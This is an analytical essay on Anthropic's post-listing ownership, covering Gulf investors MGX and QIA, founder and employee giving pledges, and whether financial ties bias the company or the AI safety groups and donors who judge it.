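The sizes of MGX's and QIA's stakes are undisclosed. But Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg its holding had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The holding's total value also includes what MGX paid, so MGX must own at least about 206 million shares, or about 1.5% of all shares, compared with Google's 13.4%.

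Sources disagree about when MGX became a shareholder. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* treats QIA as the only known Middle Eastern investor before February 2026, but Varghese writes that MGX already held a stake by then. The size of MGX's gain, about $20 billion, supports Varghese's account. Shortly before the February round closed, MGX was in talks to invest "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Anthropic's share price rose roughly fourfold between that round and the close of the first day of trading, so an investment of less than $1 billion would have gained about $3 billion at most. Shares bought in May had risen by only 65%, so MGX would have had to supply about $26 billion of that month's $65 billion round to gain the other $17 billion.

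The FTX shares would account for most of the gap. Mubadala's affiliate bought some 167 million of them at about $3 each, adjusted for the ten-for-one split, and they had gained nearly $16 billion by the first day's close. MGX has probably either taken over those shares from Mubadala, its founding partner, or bought others early and cheaply. It could also have put far more into the February round than Bloomberg's sources expected. If the FTX shares are the explanation, most of Abu Dhabi's profit comes from a purchase that brought Anthropic no money.

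Anthropic's *S-1* describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners", and no Gulf fund was among the seven companies Anthropic named as buyers of those shares at the listing. MGX must therefore have bought Class A shares, which give it a small vote that Amazon and Google lack. That vote has little practical weight because the founders hold a majority.

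MGX has also invested in Anthropic's competitors. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in that company, and joined xAI's $20 billion round. It also owns shares in SpaceX, xAI's parent, which rents computing power to Anthropic among others. MGX can do well whichever developer comes out ahead, so it has less reason than an investor in Anthropic alone to push Anthropic to beat the others. The greater concern is that a shareholder in three rivals may learn things from each that the other two would like to know.

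### Did Anthropic need the money?

Amodei's argument depended on Anthropic needing Gulf money, and the funding record since then only partly supports it. If MGX put in hundreds of millions of dollars in February, that was less than a thirtieth of the $30 billion Anthropic raised, and other investors would very likely have covered it. By November the company and its selling shareholders could take in $119.5 billion at the listing, more than the $100 billion Amodei had thought was available in the whole region.

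He could not have known this in July 2025. Anthropic's valuation tripled in the round two months later, but American investors could instead have lost interest in AI before the company could pay its own way. Taking Gulf money insured against that risk. Gulf interest may also have helped Anthropic ask a higher price from all its investors, because more of them were bidding for its shares. Still, his claim that Anthropic needed Gulf capital to stay at the frontier looks weaker than it did when he made it, though the money probably made staying there easier and safer.

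The enrichment Amodei regretted has also become easier to measure, and it has turned out to be large. MGX's $20 billion gain is about two-fifths of the $49 billion that investors committed to its first fund. MGX spends heavily on computing infrastructure. With its partners, it has bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding the business. It is also planning a campus in France with the AI developer Mistral and the state bank Bpifrance. These projects would probably have gone ahead without the Anthropic investment, because Abu Dhabi already had plenty of money.

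The leverage he worried about should have shrunk, because Anthropic can now sell new shares on the stock market and no longer depends on a few large funds agreeing to a private round. But anyone who can legally buy American shares can now buy Anthropic's on the Nasdaq, so the company can no longer turn away a Saudi fund as it did in 2024.

### The charge of inconsistency

In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China. The paper says that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", and urges Washington to tighten chip export controls and stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Two weeks later the company announced the funding round in which both Gulf funds invested.

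In the Intercept article *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) objected that the paper did not mention that Anthropic is part-owned by Abu Dhabi, which he called "a repressive and authoritarian monarchy". He took the omission as a sign that Anthropic is "as calculating and ethically flexible as any of its competitors", despite the reputation for principle it had won in a dispute with the Pentagon. He also argued that American agencies already use AI for some of the purposes Anthropic condemns in China, and that technology companies cite a race with China to resist regulation.

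Anthropic said in the paper that it concentrates on China because the Chinese Communist Party is the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". China is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled developers close to the frontier. The UAE has no comparable developers, and owning a percent or two of an American company does not put it in the lead. Believing that China must not win the competition is consistent with believing that a Gulf fund may hold shares in one of the American competitors.

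But elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic extended its concern beyond China to "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems", and warned that Chinese surveillance technology had helped autocrats in other countries suppress dissent. A reader could fairly ask whether the governments that concern Anthropic include any of its shareholders. Owning shares is different from having access to AI systems. Anthropic could have explained this in a paragraph, and Amodei had already drawn a version of the distinction for his staff.

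Biddle also complains that Anthropic seldom acknowledges the Emirati stake in public, which is only partly fair. The company named MGX when it announced the February round, and MGX has advertised its investments. But Anthropic has not defended the decision to outsiders as frankly as Amodei defended it internally, in remarks that were leaked.

The charge of hypocrisy is strongest if Anthropic's principle is that authoritarian governments should not benefit from AI, but Amodei gave up that principle in writing. The investments are consistent with the principle that these governments should not control powerful AI, as long as the shareholders do not gain influence over what Anthropic builds or where it builds.

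### Policy toward the Gulf

Such influence would show first in Anthropic's advice to the US government, which decides how many advanced chips the Gulf states can import. In December 2025, three months after QIA invested, Chhabra testified against selling China even chips somewhat weaker than Nvidia's best. He also noted that Anthropic had barred companies from using its models if owners based in China or other restricted regions held a majority stake. The company evidently thinks states can exert influence through ownership, but its threshold of more than half is far above any plausible Gulf stake in Anthropic.

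Chhabra's hard line on China is weak evidence that Anthropic is independent of its Gulf shareholders, because they had little reason to want a softer one. The UAE and Qatar compete with China for American chips, and a ban on sales to Chinese buyers could leave more for them. His remarks about the rest of the world are more relevant to the Gulf. He praised the Trump administration for promoting American AI abroad and said the exports should consist of "American models running on American chips in American data centers". If he meant data centers on American soil, he was restating Amodei's July position. But if he meant data centers owned by American companies, they could be in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic would be endorsing the kind of project Amodei had told his staff he opposed.

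## Whether the money biases Anthropic or those who judge it

Some critics of Anthropic's funding argue that investors have changed how the company behaves. Others argue that the AI safety community judges Anthropic too gently because many of the community's funders and members will gain if the company succeeds. Either accusation can be true without the other. Amazon could push Anthropic into a decision that safety researchers then condemn, or researchers could be soft on a company that ignores its investors.

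The financial ties between Anthropic and the community are well documented, but it is much harder to establish whether they affect anyone's judgment. It would be good evidence of bias if a group excused in Anthropic what it condemned in OpenAI, or if a funder cut off grantees after they criticized the company. Harsh public criticism of Anthropic from people who stand to lose by criticizing it would be evidence against bias.

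### Donors who own shares and fund safety groups

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are among the largest funders of AI safety work, both bought Anthropic shares in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made about $336 million in AI safety grants between 2017 and 2024. The recipients it lists include the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

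Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, also sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Tallinn had argued for Muehlhauser's appointment because he wanted a director who shared his own worries, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. For a time, Muehlhauser both helped oversee Anthropic and decided on grants to groups that might criticize it.

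Moskovitz and his wife reportedly moved about $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025. That figure comes from Longterm Wiki, a weak source that also lists a $595 billion valuation for a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. If the amount is right and the nonprofit kept the shares, they were worth at least $2 billion at the close of the first day's trading. Moskovitz can no longer profit personally from those shares, but they were only part of his holding. The nonprofit can also give away more if Anthropic does well, so any group hoping for its grants has a financial interest in the company's success.

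The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit from the start, bought shares in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. It now operates as Macroscopic Ventures. It gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to the reference entry *Macroscopic Ventures*. It has also funded the Institute for Law and AI and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Some charities that own Anthropic shares have signed their votes over to Dario Amodei. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that do this among the contracts published with the October filing. The proxies add little to Amodei's power, because the founders already control general shareholder votes, but they leave the charities with one less way to object.

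### Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used to share a home with her brother. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Anthropic did not announce the appointment but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025), who reported it in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

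Karnofsky has said publicly that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and also has equity in OpenAI. He will not say how much, and he does not claim that the conflict leaves his views unaffected. He has also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocates would, if anything, lower the value of the family's shares.

Readers can discount his arguments accordingly, which is the purpose of disclosure. Disclosure works less well for grants, because outsiders can read a conflicted person's essay and look for flaws, but they rarely see the applications that a funder turned down.

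### Money that safety groups may come to need

The ties described so far involve a few rich people. Anthropic's listing has created many more potential donors, and the largest sums come from the seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that it had reached nearly $80 billion by October. At the listing price, it came to $112 billion. The pledge grew because the shares became more valuable, not because the founders promised a larger percentage.

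| Giver | Commitment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the listing price | voluntary and revocable |
| Anthropic | 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion listing valuation | board may add shares as the company grows |
| Employees | individual pledges and donations | company match of up to 3-to-1 |

The words "voluntary" and "revocable" come from Anthropic's filing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the size of all this giving depends on the share price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nonprofits therefore have months to court donors whose fortunes are still held in Anthropic shares.

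The company's own contribution goes to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose by half and the board added the shares, the fund would own 7% of the company, and its holding would be worth 2.1 times as much as before. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so a nonprofit that wants its money must please Anthropic. The fund may not matter much to safety groups, however, because the examples Anthropic gives are large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI threatens. The fund cannot use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

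The founders' and employees' money matters more, because many of them have ties to effective altruism and some care most about AI safety. Just 1% of the founders' pledge would give the field $1.1 billion, more than three times what Open Philanthropy gave it over eight years, by Longterm Wiki's count. Much of the new money may also go through Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts that it will be one of two main channels for the new fortunes.

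Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in February 2026, has since noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review AI companies' safety claims. The policy recommends that companies have independent bodies check these claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares but hopes for donations from people who do would probably meet this requirement, although its budget would still depend on the share price.

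Safety groups have very different rules about such donations. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from developers' employees. Transformer disclosed a tie of its own, as its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

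### The case that the community is too gentle

Critics inside the AI safety community argue that the bias began long before anyone had billions to give away. Donors bought shares in a company run by people they knew, and prominent figures encouraged engineers to work there. An investment looks like an endorsement, and people who have publicly endorsed a company find it awkward to denounce it later. The career advice group 80,000 Hours continued to recommend jobs at Anthropic as the company turned from research to commercial products and then to military work. In 2025 the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust included the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

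On this account, funders can be biased without being corrupt. They back people whose approach seems sensible to them, and people who own shares in an AI company are likely to find it more sensible to make AI companies safer than to shut them down. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, goes further and says Coefficient Giving has not funded her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

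Coefficient could have rejected the protest group's application for other reasons. It has also given MIRI, which wants AI development stopped, more money than any other AI safety group on Longterm Wiki's list. The argument about shared assumptions is harder to answer. Coefficient has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, but donors who made their money at Anthropic are unlikely to correct the one that worries these critics.

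### Owners and grantees who criticize Anthropic

Tallinn is the best counterexample. He told Semafor in 2023 that he had invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care", and that this plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, but was not sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be building such systems. He also wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models, which would have hurt his investment.

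So owning shares did not stop Tallinn from speaking out. But he was already rich and didn't need a grant from anyone, so his example is weaker evidence of how a small nonprofit with a year's funding would behave. He has since defended a policy of investing in AI and spending the gains on safety. He thinks Anthropic would have found the money without him, and that his giving matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares do best. This makes sense as a hedge, but it also means the budget for safety work rises and falls with the value of the companies that work is supposed to restrain.

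METR provides a more direct test, because assessing AI companies is its job. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic filed for its listing six days later, so bad publicity at that point could have been especially costly.

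METR's funding is indirectly tied to Anthropic's shareholders. Longterm Wiki lists more than $10 million for METR from Coefficient Giving, but nearly all of that is a grant for a project shared with the research organization RAND, so METR's own part is unclear. METR's review is good evidence that a group with indirect ties can still criticize Anthropic severely. But METR has the strictest donation rules of the groups Transformer describes, and the review came out before most Anthropic employees could give away their shares.

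Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, went further that month and urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. His nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Eric Schmidt's foundation, among others. All three are connected to people who invested in Anthropic's first round, and their money supported the work of someone who now urges Anthropic's safety-minded staff to leave. But Bengio was famous long before he received it and would have had an audience without it.

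These cases show that Anthropic's money has not silenced the AI safety community. Milder effects are still plausible, such as a group choosing a softer adjective in a report or a research topic that no donor will dislike. The risk will grow after spring 2027, when employees can give freely and the groups that accept their money start to plan budgets around it.

Pledging gains to charity, the defense Anthropic's supporters offer most often, reduces bias less than it appears to. It weakens the motive of personal greed, but a donor who wants to cure malaria or prevent an AI catastrophe still has a reason, perhaps a more respectable one, to want the shares to rise. The pledges also give hundreds of charities that own no shares an interest in Anthropic's success.

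### The opposite charge

Some critics think safety donors have too much influence over Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulations that would hold back smaller competitors. Others who share his view add that donors linked to effective altruism fund the groups that demand regulation and also backed Anthropic, which supports it.

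According to Transformer, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safety regulation, and its employees gave $401,250 to the campaigns of four such politicians. This spending doesn't show that Anthropic's early funders control the company. Tallinn wanted a pause and a cap on computing power, and Anthropic has adopted neither. Amodei was also worried about AI before he took the funders' money, and they gave it to him for that reason, so we would expect them to agree later with or without pressure.

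The claim about smaller competitors also fits Anthropic's record poorly. The California law it endorsed in 2025, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic was one of the few companies that had to comply.

### Has the money changed what Anthropic does?

Investors changed Anthropic's conduct only if they wanted something the company would not otherwise have done, had a way to press for it, and got it because they pressed for it. Amazon and Google clearly have ways to press, through chips, cloud sales and money tied to targets. The best evidence for the other two conditions would be a document in which an investor asks for a change that Anthropic then makes, and the best evidence against them would be a request that Anthropic refused even though refusing hurt the company.

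An earlier California bill, SB 1047, comes fairly close to testing whether the money biases Anthropic. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, and Google objected to it in 2024. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill, which critics still cite as lobbying against strong regulation. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Anthropic ended up on the opposite side from Google, one of its largest shareholders, but only after winning changes that suited both companies.

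Two decisions Anthropic made in February 2026 are more revealing when compared. On 24 February, less than two weeks after closing a $30 billion round, the company published a new Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped what many people had understood as a promise to pause development if the risks passed certain thresholds. The same week, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defense contractors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon and would presumably have preferred a settlement.

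Investors' influence alone cannot explain both the policy change and the refusal, because Anthropic had the same shareholders all week. Critics see the change as removing an obstacle to growth for the sake of those investors, and admirers treat the refusal as proof that Anthropic cannot be bought, but the founders' own beliefs might explain both decisions. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing a company down, and someone who thinks a pause by one developer achieves little can drop a promise to pause and still refuse to build autonomous weapons.

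An investor who took a long view could have approved of the refusal. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. The supply-chain label put far more business at risk, but the dispute also won the company a reputation for principle, which helps it attract customers and staff.

Critics found more signs of retreat as the listing approached. Protesters left messages outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, reported complaints that the company had gone back on its promises about regulation. Mowshowitz thought the draft prospectus played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also read it as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if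 the whole industry did. A company selling shares wants to sound like a safe investment, and the tone shows that Anthropic adjusts its language for investors, but not whether it also adjusts its decisions. The condition about slowing down is consistent with the policy it had adopted in February.

Some of Anthropic's choices have cost shareholders money. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the company's charitable commitments as a large non-cash expense. A board that cared only about returns would have had little reason to accept that expense unless it thought the goodwill was worth it.

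In his 2025 message about Gulf money, Amodei foresaw unspoken leverage. Such leverage would leave no written record, so the lack of a recorded request is weak evidence that Anthropic is independent.

The founders also have a direct motive to care about the share price, with or without pressure from Amazon. Their equity was worth about $140 billion at the listing price, or roughly $20 billion each on average, and each would keep about $4 billion after giving away the promised 80%. Employees own shares too, and as Mowshowitz reads it, the founders would need their support to overrule the trust. If Anthropic does put growth ahead of safety, its outside investors may have had very little to do with it.
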